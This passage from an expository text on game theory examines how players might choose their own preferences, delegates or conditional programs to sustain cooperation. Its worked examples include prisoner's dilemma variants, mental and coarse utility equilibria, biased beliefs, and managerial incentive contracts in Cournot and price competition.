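Macintosh thinks Sen's moral agent is "conflicted, not moral". If Ann still prefers the outcome in which she defects alone to mutual cooperation, but also prefers to choose as if the reverse were true, she ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders. He thinks strengthening the second preference doesn't remove the contradiction, because a preference for cooperating with someone who cooperates amounts to a preference for mutual cooperation. He argues that she must replace her old preferences altogether.

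The contradiction arises only if both rankings are supposed to guide the same choice. In the two-stage construction, the first ranking guides the choice of preferences and the second guides the choice of action. Macintosh's own solution separates their roles in the same way, since he judges the new preferences by the old ones. Whether a single person can put aside her first ranking once the second stage begins is a separate problem. It also arises for the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to cooperate with those who share its disposition.

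### Raub's near-equilibrium

Macintosh finds it unclear whether Sen thought that a rational individual would make the change without encouragement. Raub (1990), in *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, made this a question about equilibrium. In his preference adaptation game, any number of actors each choose the ordering of outcomes they will act on. In the underlying situation, individually rational behaviour leads to an outcome that could be improved for some without making anyone worse off.

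Raub shows that, under fairly general conditions, it is an ε-equilibrium for all players to adopt a generalised form of Sen's assurance preferences. In an ε-equilibrium, a concept from the economist Roy Radner, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which ε is zero.

This result is weaker than the table above seemed to establish. Mutual assurance was an exact equilibrium there, but the table allowed only three utility functions. Raub's theorem covers many actors, but a separate calculation for two prisoners shows what can go wrong when players can choose from more utility functions.

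Sen's ordering doesn't settle how confident Ben must be of Ann's cooperation before he cooperates. Let *d* be the value he now puts on defecting alone, and leave his other utilities at 3, 1 and 0. If Ann cooperates with probability *r*, he expects 3*r* from cooperating and *dr* + (1 − *r*) from defecting. He prefers to cooperate if *r* is greater than

*p* = 1/(4 − *d*).

When *d* is 2, *p* is one half. Ben will cooperate if he thinks Ann is more likely to cooperate than to defect, and he is indifferent if he thinks the two are equally likely.

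Ann can take advantage of this by adopting preferences under which her best reply is always the opposite of Ben's move. Surprisingly, a moderate concern for his welfare has this effect. If she adds 0.66 of his payoff to her own, her utilities are as follows.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4.98 | 3.30 |
| Ann defects | 5.00 | 1.66 |

Ann now slightly prefers to defect if Ben cooperates and strongly prefers to cooperate if he defects. Ben wants to match her action and she wants to avoid matching his, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, Ann cooperates half the time to make Ben indifferent between his two actions, and Ben cooperates about 98.8 per cent of the time to make Ann indifferent between hers. Ben's probability of cooperating must be this high because Ann gains very little by defecting if he cooperates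 and loses a lot by defecting if he defects.

Ben therefore almost always cooperates, while Ann does so only half the time. Her concrete payoff is about 3.96 and his is about 1.52. Ann gets more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation because she adopted a utility function that gives weight to Ben's interests.

As the weight on Ben's payoff approaches two thirds from below, the probability that he cooperates approaches 1. For any threshold *p*, Ann's payoff then approaches

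3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2(1 − *p*),

which is 4 when *p* is one half. She can't do better than this against Ben. If she cooperated with a probability below *p*, he would defect and she would get at most 1. If she cooperated with a higher probability, she would give up some of the gain from defecting. The limit is what she would get as a Stackelberg leader who could commit to a random choice, as the baker would have liked to do with her butter and margarine.

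At a weight of exactly two thirds, Ann is indifferent whenever Ben cooperates, and the induced game has many equilibria. Ann gets 4 in one of them and 3 in another, where both players always cooperate. Just below two thirds the equilibrium is unique, so an analyst can't rule out the deviation by assuming that it would lead to an equilibrium that Ann dislikes.

Her new preferences are not part of an equilibrium either. If Ben foresaw them, he would do best to keep his original payoffs. He would then defect, and Ann, wanting to do the opposite of what he does, would cooperate and spend all five years in prison. Even so, her deviation only has to be profitable against assurance preferences to rule out their mutual adoption as an exact equilibrium.

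### How small the gain can be

Ben can limit Ann's potential gain by having only a slight preference for mutual cooperation over defecting alone. The table shows how his threshold and her best prospect change with *d*.

| Value Ben puts on defecting alone (*d*) | Probability of Ann's cooperation he requires (*p*) | Payoff Ann can approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
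| 2.9 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| 2.99 | 0.99 | 3.02 |

The more Ben hates to betray a cooperator, the more defection he will tolerate from Ann before he defects himself. If he only just prefers not to betray her, he will defect as soon as he suspects that she might. At *d* = 2.95, Ann could gain at most about 0.095 years, or five weeks, by adopting contrary preferences instead of assurance preferences. But if she were wrong about Ben and he had kept his payoffs, she would lose the one year of freedom she could otherwise count on. A prisoner with any doubt about the other would probably forgo the five weeks, which is a reason to take a near-equilibrium seriously here.

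Some gain remains as long as *d* is below 3. More generally, if Ben strictly prefers to cooperate when Ann is certain to cooperate, he will still prefer it when she defects with a very small probability, and Ann can gain from those defections.

An exact equilibrium does exist at *d* = 3, where Ben is indifferent between mutual cooperation and defecting alone. He is then willing to cooperate only if Ann is certain to, so *p* is 1 and no preferences she adopts can give her more than 3. If Ann adopts the same preferences as Ben, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the induced game, and neither player could have gained by adopting different ones.

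This equilibrium depends on each player breaking a tie in the other's favour. For a player with these preferences, cooperating is never strictly better than defecting, and it is worse if there is any chance that the other will defect by mistake. Raub's ε-equilibrium seems more useful, because players with genuine assurance preferences have a positive reason to cooperate with each other.

### Why assurance players may still defect

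So far we have assumed that two assurance players will cooperate. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the game between them. If Ann expects Ben to defect, she prefers to defect, and the same is true of Ben. In a third equilibrium, each cooperates half the time and gets an average concrete payoff of 2.25. A player who knows that the other has assurance preferences can't tell from that alone which equilibrium to expect.

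Macintosh puts great weight on whether the prisoners can see each other's actions. If Ann moves first and Ben sees what she does, the difficulty disappears. Ben will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She would cooperate even with her original payoffs, so only Ben needs to have changed his. Her contrary preferences would no longer help her, because Ben would be responding to her action and not to a probability. But the prisoners in the standard dilemma choose in secret, and Macintosh thinks assurance preferences fail in that case. Each prisoner wants to cooperate if the other will, but neither has a reason to be the first to settle on cooperating.

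His verdict is too strong if it means that assurance players never cooperate in secret. If each is confident enough that the other will cooperate, both will, and defecting would be irrational. But they lack a reason for that confidence.

A convention could supply one. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) argues that conventions can help a society reach the better of several equilibria by appealing only to each individual's interest. If prisoners in Ann and Ben's circle have always kept quiet, Ann and Ben will each expect the other to do the same, and with assurance preferences neither will want to confess. But a custom of confessing would be just as stable, so convention explains how cooperation continues better than it explains how it starts.

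The prisoners might talk beforehand. If Ann promises to cooperate and Ben believes her, he will cooperate and she will want to keep her promise. But she would want him to believe it even if she meant to defect, because defecting alone is worth 2 to her and mutual defection only 1. Her promise is therefore poor evidence of what she intends. It would be better evidence if she disliked betrayal enough to value defecting alone at less than 1. Then, if she expected to defect, she would want him to defect too and would have no reason to mislead him. But someone who dislikes betrayal that much cooperates whenever the chance that the other player will cooperate is above a third, and a contrary player could approach a payoff of 4.33 against her.

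The same conflict arises in choosing *p* generally. A higher *p* leaves an exploiter less to gain, which brings the preferences closer to an exact equilibrium, but it also makes cooperation harder to begin. When *p* is 0.99, each prisoner must be 99 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before doing so, and a small suspicion on either side is enough to produce mutual defection.

If Ann must give something up to change her preferences, the change itself could give Ben some reassurance. Suppose she loses half a year of liberty by acquiring assurance preferences. If both then defect, she ends with 0.5, whereas she could have had 1 by keeping her original payoffs. Ben can infer that she expects something better than mutual defection, but only if he assumes that she chose her preferences deliberately. He cannot infer this if she gave up nothing to change them.

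A player who doubts that two assurance players will cooperate can instead choose to cooperate unconditionally. This guarantees her a payoff of 3 against an assurance player, who knows that she will cooperate and so has no reason to defect. The only risk is that the other player has kept his original payoffs. If two assurance players end up in their mixed equilibrium, the preference stage with the original three options has an equilibrium in which all three are used. Each prisoner adopts assurance preferences with probability 8/19, keeps the original payoffs with probability 6/19 and always cooperates with probability 5/19. Each option then has an average payoff of about 2.05. Prisoners who keep their payoffs do well against unconditional cooperators, who in turn do well against assurance players.

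In *Endogenous Preferences and Social-Dilemma Institutions*, Poulsen and Poulsen find a similar mixture, using a model built to explain why some people in experiments are selfish and others are not. They report a unique distribution of preferences for a wide range of institutions, in which reciprocal, altruistic and selfish people coexist. If this is right, we shouldn't expect everyone in a social dilemma to settle on the same preferences, even if most would benefit from doing so.

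Both players may also keep their original preferences, because mutual defection, like any pure equilibrium, remains an equilibrium outcome when players choose their preferences. Panchekha calls it "an equilibrium outcome, but a dumb one" when each prisoner defects believing that the other's preferences haven't changed. He has a point if the only choices are assurance preferences and the original payoffs, because changing can't hurt Ann and might help her. The case for changing is weaker if some people always cooperate, since she would lose 2 by changing whenever she met one.

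### Preferring to cooperate with one's own kind

Macintosh tries to solve these problems with preferences that depend on what the other player prefers. His ideal prisoner most prefers to defect against anyone who always cooperates, anyone who always defects, and anyone he knows has defected or is likely to. He next prefers mutual cooperation. Third, he prefers cooperating with someone who shares his first two preferences to defecting alone against them.

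Macintosh's prisoner gets 5 against an unconditional cooperator, where an assurance player would get 3. He also has a defence against Ann's contrary preferences, because he can see that she doesn't share his preferences, so he is not bound to cooperate with her. An assurance player considers only how likely she is to cooperate. The prisoner's preferences don't fit the construction used so far, in which a utility function assigns values only to combinations of actions.

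Macintosh believes that two such prisoners would cooperate even in secret, because each sees the other as the right kind of person and wants to cooperate with him, whatever he then does. But Macintosh also tells them to defect against anyone who is likely to defect, an exception meant to protect them from the bad equilibrium. If each expects the other to defect, defecting satisfies each one's strongest preference, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

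In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an instruction for delegates without this exception: cooperate if the other delegate's instruction is the same as this one, and otherwise defect. Two delegates with this instruction will cooperate whatever they expect of each other, because they only have to compare their instructions.

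## Which outcomes can be sustained by chosen preferences

With suitable preferences, Ann and Ben can both stay silent and each get 3 years of freedom instead of 1. But no preferences can sustain an outcome in which Ann stays silent and Ben confesses. She would get 0, but she could guarantee herself at least 1 by adopting a preference for confessing whatever he does.

Every game has a lower limit of this kind. A player's maxmin value is the highest concrete payoff it can guarantee itself without knowing what the other will do. A player never has to accept less, because it can always adopt preferences that make its maxmin action dominant. Economists call an outcome individually rational if it gives every player at least its maxmin value.

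In the Greek debt game, each government can guarantee itself 1 by giving way. Default gives each 0, less than that guarantee, so it fails the test. The other three outcomes pass, including the compromise in which Athens accepts austerity and Brussels gives aid. The compromise is not an equilibrium of the original game. Whether chosen preferences can sustain it depends on which utility functions the governments can adopt.

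### Contracts that reward a target

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who hire delegates. Each player signs a contract with its delegate, the contracts become common knowledge, and the delegates play the base game. Because a delegate wants whatever pays best, the contract determines its adopted utility function. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The paper shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game.

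Not every Pareto optimal outcome can be sustained. It is Pareto optimal for Ann to stay silent while Ben confesses, because any change would take away some of his 5 years, but Ann would never hire a delegate who left her with 0. According to Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, the theorem also assumes separable utility, meaning that the value people put on money doesn't depend on the actions taken in the game. Polo and Tedeschi drop this assumption and prove that observable contracts can sustain every individually rational outcome, whether or not it is efficient.

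A simple contract shows how a target can support cooperation. Suppose Ann pays her delegate $10 for each year of freedom he wins her, up to $30, and Ben hires a delegate on the same terms. If we ignore what the wages cost Ann and Ben, the delegates play the following game for money.

| | Ben's delegate cooperates | Ben's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's delegate cooperates | $30, $30 | $0, $30 |
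| Ann's delegate defects | $30, $0 | $10, $10 |

If both delegates cooperate, each earns the maximum and can't earn more by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between them. Without the cap, Ann's delegate would defect to win her 5 years and earn $50.

Neither Ann nor Ben can do better by offering a delegate different terms, because the other side's delegate cooperates only if he is certain of cooperation in return. A prisoner who is indifferent between mutual cooperation and defecting alone behaves the same way.

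This argument depends on how the delegates break ties. If Ben's delegate cooperates, Ann's delegate earns $30 whether or not he cooperates too, so he has no financial reason to do so. Ann could pay her delegate an extra dollar for mutual cooperation, but that would give him assurance preferences, which Ben could exploit by hiring a delegate with contrary preferences.

The capped contracts also leave mutual defection as an equilibrium, since a delegate who cooperates alone earns nothing. Removing it would require at least one delegate to prefer cooperating with a defector, and the other player could then exploit him. If the delegates are never indifferent, no pair of contracts can make mutual cooperation both stable and the delegates' only equilibrium. Uniqueness in this dilemma therefore requires a further assumption about what indifferent delegates do or which equilibrium they expect.

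### Mental equilibrium

People can also commit themselves through their emotions. Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado (2017), in *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, give the example of a passenger whose flight has been cancelled. She may stay calm if the other passengers leave quietly, but she is likely to become genuinely angry if she hears that the airline rebooked someone who complained persistently. Winter and colleagues call an adopted utility function a mental state and place no limits on which one a player may have.

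A combination of actions is a mental equilibrium if some set of mental states meets two conditions. First, the actions must be a Nash equilibrium of the induced game. Second, no player can switch to a mental state that, with the others' states unchanged, creates a Nash equilibrium with a higher concrete payoff for that player. A single better equilibrium is enough to make a player switch, even if the new game also has worse ones. Winter and colleagues consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

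In a two-player game, the mental equilibria are exactly the individually rational outcomes. To sustain such an outcome, each player adopts preferences that lead it to reward the other for playing its part and punish it for doing anything else. The punishment must leave the other player no better off than the intended outcome would, and an action that does this always exists if the outcome is individually rational.

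In the Greek example, Athens adopts a preference for accepting austerity if and only if Brussels gives aid, and Brussels adopts a preference for giving aid if and only if Athens accepts austerity. The compromise, in which Athens accepts austerity and Brussels gives aid, is then an equilibrium, and each side gets 2. If Athens now hardened its preferences, Brussels would withhold aid and Athens would get 0. Hardening would have given Athens 3 if Brussels had kept its original payoffs.

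By the same theorem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only mental equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance preferences sustain cooperation exactly under this definition, whereas Raub found only a near-equilibrium, in which Ann could gain almost a year by adopting contrary preferences. The results differ because contrary preferences lead to a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Winter and colleagues exclude such equilibria, so their definition does not count Ann's change as profitable. They did this so that they could allow any preferences, since mixing over all possible utility functions would be very hard to analyse, but the restriction leaves out a real opportunity for exploitation.

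### Four or more players

Excluding mixed equilibria has absurd results when there are at least four players, because every combination of actions becomes a mental equilibrium, even one that gives everybody less than they could guarantee themselves. Suppose the combination is four people all burning their savings. All four adopt preferences that favor this outcome. If anyone refuses, two of them want the number of people who refuse to be even, and the other two want it to be odd.

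If anyone refuses, two people are always dissatisfied, and either can fix this by changing their own action. That makes the other two dissatisfied, so the group can never settle. If one person adopts more sensible preferences, the other three still include at least one of each kind, and the bonfire is still the only equilibrium. Under the original definition, therefore, nobody has a reason to change their preferences.

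Winter and colleagues call such equilibria artificial and amend the definition. A player may now also change its mental state if the new one gives it a dominant action that guarantees it a higher concrete payoff than before. Every mental equilibrium is then individually rational, but with three or more players, some individually rational outcomes are not mental equilibria.

They apply the amended definition to a public good game in which *n* people each decide whether to give their endowment to a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by *k*, which is more than 1 but less than *n*, and divides it equally among everyone. With ordinary preferences, nobody gives. In a mental equilibrium, either nobody gives or at least *n*/*k* people do. With ten people and a multiplier of 2.5, for example, the number of contributors can be only zero or at least four. If only three people gave, each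 would get back three quarters of what they gave, and could do better by adopting a preference for never giving.

### Treating some outcomes as equal

The preferences in these constructions can be strange, since a player may prefer a lower payoff to a higher one simply because this deters somebody else. Halpern and colleagues allow a much smaller change, in which a player may stop distinguishing between payoffs within some range but may never reverse their order. In their example, a car buyer treats $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000, in the hope of an offer near $16,000.

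A coarse utility equilibrium consists of a combination of actions and a grouping of each player's payoffs. Each player's action must be a best reply when the player treats all payoffs in a group as equal, and no player can raise its true payoff by grouping its payoffs differently. The capped contracts in the prisoner's dilemma have the same structure, since the delegates treat 3 years and 5 years as equal.

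Consider two firms with no production costs that each choose an output between 0 and 1. The price is 1 minus their total output, so a firm that produces *q* when its rival produces *Q* earns *q*(1 − *q* − *Q*). In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Each would earn 1/8 if both produced 1/4, but a profit-maximizing firm would respond to a rival's output of 1/4 by producing 3/8 and earn about 0.141.

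Suppose each firm regards all profits of 1/8 or more as equally good. If both produce 1/4, neither has any reason to change. Now suppose firm 1 adopts a different grouping of profits. If firm 2 still earns at least 1/8, firm 1 gets at most 1/8, because the two firms together can never earn more than 1/4. If firm 2 earns less than 1/8, it prefers any increase in profit, so it plays its true best reply. Firm 1 then gets at most what a Stackelberg leader would, which is also 1/8. Firm 1 therefore can't gain by changing its grouping, so sharing the monopoly output is a coarse utility equilibrium.

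As with the capped contracts, each firm must pass up extra profit that it is indifferent to. Adopting this indifference is less odd than adopting a taste for losses, but it gives the firm no positive reason to keep its output low.

Limiting the available preferences doesn't by itself exclude many outcomes. In the weakest version of the concept, a player has no reason to switch to a new grouping if at least one of the resulting equilibria leaves it no better off. Any outcome that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs can then be sustained, and so can some stranger ones. Suppose both firms treat all profits as equal, with firm 1 producing 1/2 and firm 2 producing nothing. If firm 2 starts to care about profit, firm 1 might produce 1 and flood the market, since it is indifferent to the loss. Firm 2 would then gain nothing by changing its preferences.

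Halpern and colleagues find this implausible, because firm 1 is still content to produce 1/2. In their preferred version, players change their actions only when doing so improves their own grouped payoff. Firm 1 therefore stays at 1/2, firm 2 produces 1/4 and earns 1/16, and the original arrangement cannot be sustained. Their strictest version, which rules out a gain in any equilibrium after a change, requires both players to do at least as well as in every Nash equilibrium of the base game. The Greek debt game has no such outcome, because each government gets 3 in one of the game's Nash equilibria.

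### Mistaken beliefs in place of new preferences

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) keep preferences fixed but let players hold false beliefs about each other's strategies. A player's biased-belief function maps each strategy the opponent might actually play to the strategy the player believes the opponent is playing. Each player chooses a best reply to this belief. In equilibrium, no player could get a higher true payoff by having a different biased-belief function.

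In the two-firm game above, a firm can earn more from a false belief than from an accurate one if its rival is realistic. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If firm 1 is instead convinced that firm 2 will produce nothing, it produces the monopoly output of 1/2. Firm 2 correctly expects this and cuts its output to 1/4, so firm 1 earns 1/8. This works only if firm 1 keeps its false belief, since it would reduce its output to 3/8 if it learned firm 2's true output.

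The original equilibrium can also survive, but it requires a different kind of fixed belief. If each firm believes that the other will produce 1/3 whatever the evidence, neither can gain by becoming more optimistic, because its rival won't respond.

Biased beliefs can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Ann believes Ben will do, she does better by defecting, so no mistaken belief about his behaviour will make her cooperate. Heller and Winter prove more generally that if either player has a strictly dominant action, biased beliefs can lead only to Nash equilibria of the base game. A player will take a dominated action only if its preferences change.

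In games without dominant actions, Heller and Winter need further restrictions to get sharp results. They require beliefs to be monotone, so a firm may misjudge how much its rival has increased output but can't mistake an increase for a cut. They also rule out equilibria in which a player reacts to a change it hasn't noticed. Without both restrictions, a very large set of outcomes can again be sustained in many games.

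### Instructions that depend on other instructions

A player with a fixed utility function can respond to what the other player does, but not to the other's preferences. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed players who submit programs that can read each other before they act. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Ann and Ben are in such an equilibrium if both submit the instruction described at the end of the last section, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1.

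This removes the mistrust that can lead assurance players to defect and also protects Ben from exploitation, and neither result relies on a tie. Ann can't gain by defecting occasionally, because Ben's program responds to the text of her program rather than to the probability that she will cooperate.

Programs can also sustain random choices, which fixed preferences can't reliably do. Suppose Ann's and Ben's programs contain the same rule: if the programs match, Ben always cooperates and Ann defects half the time; otherwise, both defect. Ann then gets 4 years on average and Ben gets 1.5. Ben accepts this because any other program would give him at most 1. With contrary preferences, Ann could get almost the same result, but only if Ben didn't foresee them. Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to show that players can sustain any individually rational payoffs they could reach by randomising.

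Commitments that refer to each other can be circular. If Ann commits to do whatever Ben's commitment makes him do, and Ben commits to do whatever Ann's makes her do, neither has committed to anything. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet avoided this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) by fixing in advance which conditional commitments are available and what action follows from each combination. They showed that one such set can sustain all feasible, individually rational payoffs of a two-player game, even if each player is free not to commit. Theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

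Cooperation between the players can harm others. In *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes 2013), several principals can write contracts that refer to each other's contracts. When each agent can contract with only one principal, the principals can collude to reach the outcome a monopolist would choose.

Conditional instructions give two players much the same range of outcomes as unlimited preferences do, but can make the intended outcome more secure. Two prisoners who both submit "always defect" are still in equilibrium. If they instead write the same cooperative rule in different words, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect.

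### Can a theory that allows so much predict anything?

If two players can adopt any preferences, the theory rules out little except outcomes that give a player less than they could guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it allows the players to cooperate or defect, so neither result would be evidence for or against the theory.

Winter and colleagues accept that their set of outcomes is large but argue that the preferences behind each outcome are more informative. Leaving aside players who are indifferent between outcomes, they show that only assurance preferences, which they call reciprocity-seeking, can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or in Chicken. Altruism isn't enough in some dilemmas, as the calculation with weighted sums showed for Ann and Ben, and a dislike of inequality isn't enough either. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives the first player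 40 and the second 60, but if the first player defects alone, each gets 45. A first player who cares about both money and equality would therefore defect, because doing so brings more money and an equal split.

An experimenter could test this claim by asking people who cooperate what they would do if they knew that the other player had defected. But the theory doesn't predict how many people will cooperate, and the inference to reciprocity depends on excluding mixed equilibria.

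Restricting the available preferences can produce definite predictions about outcomes too. Polo and Tedeschi explain why with firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. In equilibrium, each owner chooses the point it likes best on the rival manager's reply curve, as a Stackelberg leader would. What matters is how the rival manager would respond to a small increase in output. Call this response *r*. In the two-firm game, if both managers respond in the same way and *r* lies between −1 and 1, each firm produces

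*q* = 1/(3 + *r*).

If owners can reward managers only for revenue and costs, *r* is always −1/2. Each manager cuts output by half of any increase in the other's output, and in the only equilibrium, each firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. If the contract can also depend on the rival's profit, the owners can choose *r* as well.

| Response to an extra unit of the rival's output (*r*) | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
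|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.120 |

The most cooperative outcome in this table comes from a seemingly hostile contract, which charges the manager 0.6 for each unit he produces and fines him five thirds of the rival's profit. He therefore responds to any expansion by the rival with some expansion of his own, which deters the rival's owner from expanding. Adding one term to the contract turns a single predicted outcome into a range. A change in procedure can have a similar effect. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, finds that if owners can renegotiate observable contracts before the contracts become common knowledge, the equilibria extend up to maximum joint profit.

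Different restrictions can also lead to opposite predictions. In this game, Heller and Winter predict that firms produce at least as much as their true best replies, because in equilibrium each firm's bias leads it to underestimate how much its rival will produce. Halpern and colleagues predict that if neither firm plays its true best reply, both produce less than their best replies. Both theories make sharper predictions than one that allows every preference, but to choose between them we would need separate evidence about whether firms are more likely to ignore extra profit or to underestimate their rivals' output.

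## Competing firms and public goods: when chosen preferences are aggressive and when they are friendly

The theory predicts a single outcome for two competing firms when owners can reward their managers only for revenue and costs. That restriction comes from the earliest formal models of owners who choose their managers' goals, published by John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987), and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987). In these models, owners who care only about profit first set their managers' pay. The managers see each other's contracts and then compete.

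### A bonus for every unit sold

Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose how much to sell. The margin on each unit, meaning the price minus the unit cost, is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each owner can add a bonus *t* per unit to what her manager maximises, so manager *i* maximises

*q*ᵢ(100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ + *t*ᵢ).

His best reply to the rival's output is *q*ᵢ = (100 + *t*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)/2. He sells half a unit more for each unit of bonus, and half a unit less for each unit the rival sells. Solving the two managers' replies together gives

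*q*ᵢ = (100 + 2*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)/3.

If an owner adds a bonus of 3, her manager sells 2 more units and the rival sells 1 fewer. Her profit is

*V*ᵢ = (100 − *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)(100 + 2*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)/9.

The bonus doesn't appear as a cost. Fershtman and Judd assume that the owner lowers the manager's fixed salary by the amount she expects the bonus to pay him, so his total pay stays at what he could earn elsewhere.

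With no bonuses, each firm sells 33.3 units and earns about 1,111. If only the first owner can offer a bonus, her best choice is 25. Her manager then sells 50 units and the rival sells 25, so she earns 1,250 and the rival 625. This is the Stackelberg outcome, although the managers choose at the same time.

If both owners can offer bonuses, each owner's best bonus is (100 − *t*ⱼ)/4, and the two bonuses are best responses to each other only when both are 20. Each firm then sells 40 units and earns 800. The next table shows the owners' profits if each must choose between no bonus and a bonus of 20.

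| | Owner 2 offers no bonus | Owner 2 offers 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 offers no bonus | 1,111, 1,111 | 711, 1,244 |
| Owner 1 offers 20 | 1,244, 711 | 800, 800 |

The owners are now in a prisoner's dilemma in which the bonus is the dominant choice. Their customers benefit because the margin falls from 33.3 to 20.

Fershtman and Judd's own contracts pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit. If the unit cost here is 50, the equilibrium contract puts a weight of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on revenue. If the unit cost is 20, managers care only about revenue, and at lower costs the contract penalises them for making a profit.

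These contracts also shift production towards the lower-cost firm. If the second firm's unit cost is 10 higher than the first's, the first firm's share of sales is 58 per cent without bonuses and 63 per cent with them. Fershtman and Judd count this as an efficiency gain in addition to the lower price.

### Why owners don't just fix the quantity

An owner could instead order her manager to sell 33.3 units whatever happens. Her manager would then ignore any bonus the rival's manager received, so the other owner could do no better than to give the same order. Each owner would earn 1,111. This is another case in which an equilibrium of the base game survives when players choose their preferences.

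Fershtman and Judd concede that owners who could do this probably would, since it pays better than the bonuses. But they reply that real owners write contracts before they know what demand or costs will be. An owner who gave a fixed order would sell too little in a good year and too much in a bad one. She therefore needs a manager who responds to market conditions, and such a manager will also respond to his rival's bonus. So the prediction of aggressive contracts applies best to firms whose owners must rely on their managers' judgement.

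It also depends on the number of firms. If *n* identical firms share the market above, the equilibrium bonus is

*t* = 100(*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1).

The bonus is zero for a monopolist, who has no rival to influence. It is 20 with two or three firms and about 9 with ten, and it approaches zero as the number of firms grows. Fershtman and Judd conclude that only firms in industries with a few large competitors will give their managers goals other than profit.

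### Firms that set prices

Now suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices. Firm *i* sells 100 − *p*ᵢ + 0.5*p*ⱼ units at no cost, so it loses customers when it raises its price and gains some when its rival does. The owner can make her manager act as if each unit cost *k*, by deducting that amount from his pay for every unit he sells. He then maximises

(*p*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ)(100 − *p*ᵢ + 0.5*p*ⱼ),

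and his best reply is *p*ᵢ = 50 + *k*ᵢ/2 + *p*ⱼ/4. Without any deduction, both managers charge 66.7 and each firm earns about 4,444.

An owner who raises her manager's price knows that the rival's manager will raise his by a quarter as much. If we put his reply into her profit, it becomes

*p*ᵢ(125 + *k*ⱼ/4 − 7*p*ᵢ/8),

which is highest when *p*ᵢ = (125 + *k*ⱼ/4)/1.75. If both owners deduct the same amount *k*, both managers charge (100 + *k*)/1.5. The two expressions are equal when *k* is 100/11, or about 9. Each manager then charges 72.7 and each firm earns about 4,628.

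Both firms gain this time, though each still earns less than the 5,000 it would earn if both charged 100. If an owner acts alone, her best deduction is about 8.9, which raises her profit by only 20, to 4,464, and her rival's by 160, to 4,605. In the quantity market, by contrast, the owner who acted alone gained 139 and reduced her rival's profit by 486.

Sklivas also reports that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms that compete in quantities come closer to perfect competition, while firms that compete in prices come closer to collusion.

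Fershtman and Judd point out that the difference comes from the way the firms compete, even though the firms also sold identical goods in the first market and different ones in the second. If the firms in the price example instead choose quantities and let the price adjust, they charge 80 without bonuses and about 73.7 when both owners choose bonuses. With the same products and customers, strategic contracts therefore raise the price if managers set prices and lower it if they set quantities.

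### Substitutes and complements

Economists call actions strategic substitutes if a player wants to do less when the other does more, and strategic complements if a player wants to do more when the other does more. In these examples, outputs are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements.

An owner in either market wants the rival's manager to sell less or charge more. If the managers choose outputs, she makes her own manager more aggressive, because the rival's manager responds by producing less. If they choose prices, an aggressive manager would lead the rival's to cut his price, so she makes her manager friendlier and the rival's raises his price. Players therefore adopt aggressive preferences when their actions are strategic substitutes and friendly ones when they are strategic complements.

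Lecouteux's weighted sums of payoffs show how aggressive or friendly the players will be. In equilibrium, player *i* can put a weight of 1 on its own payoff and

σᵢⱼ = (∂Πᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ ÷ ∂Πⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) × *s*ⱼ

on player *j*'s. Here Πᵢ is *i*'s concrete payoff, *x*ᵢ is its action, and *s*ⱼ is the change in *j*'s action when *i* raises its own action by a small unit. The ratio compares how much each player's action matters to the other. If the players are in identical positions the ratio is 1, and each weighs the other's payoff by exactly the slope of the other's reply.

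For the two firms with a margin of 100 minus total output, the formula gives a weight of −1/3, so each manager maximises his own firm's profit minus a third of his rival's. Each sells 37.5 units and earns his owner 937.5. The owners still earn less than if neither had been aggressive, but more than they would with sales bonuses.

The rule holds only if each player's action affects the other in the same direction, since otherwise the ratio is negative and the sign reverses. The slope *s*ⱼ is also that of the induced game, so it depends on the preferences *j* has adopted. Lecouteux notes that even if actions are complements in the base game, there may be an equilibrium in which all players are aggressive because the others are, though he thinks players are unlikely to end up there. For games in which all players are in identical positions, he gives conditions under which the base game alone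 determines the sign. Under the same conditions, the weights a player puts on all the others add up to less than 1 in absolute value, so players never become wholly cooperative.

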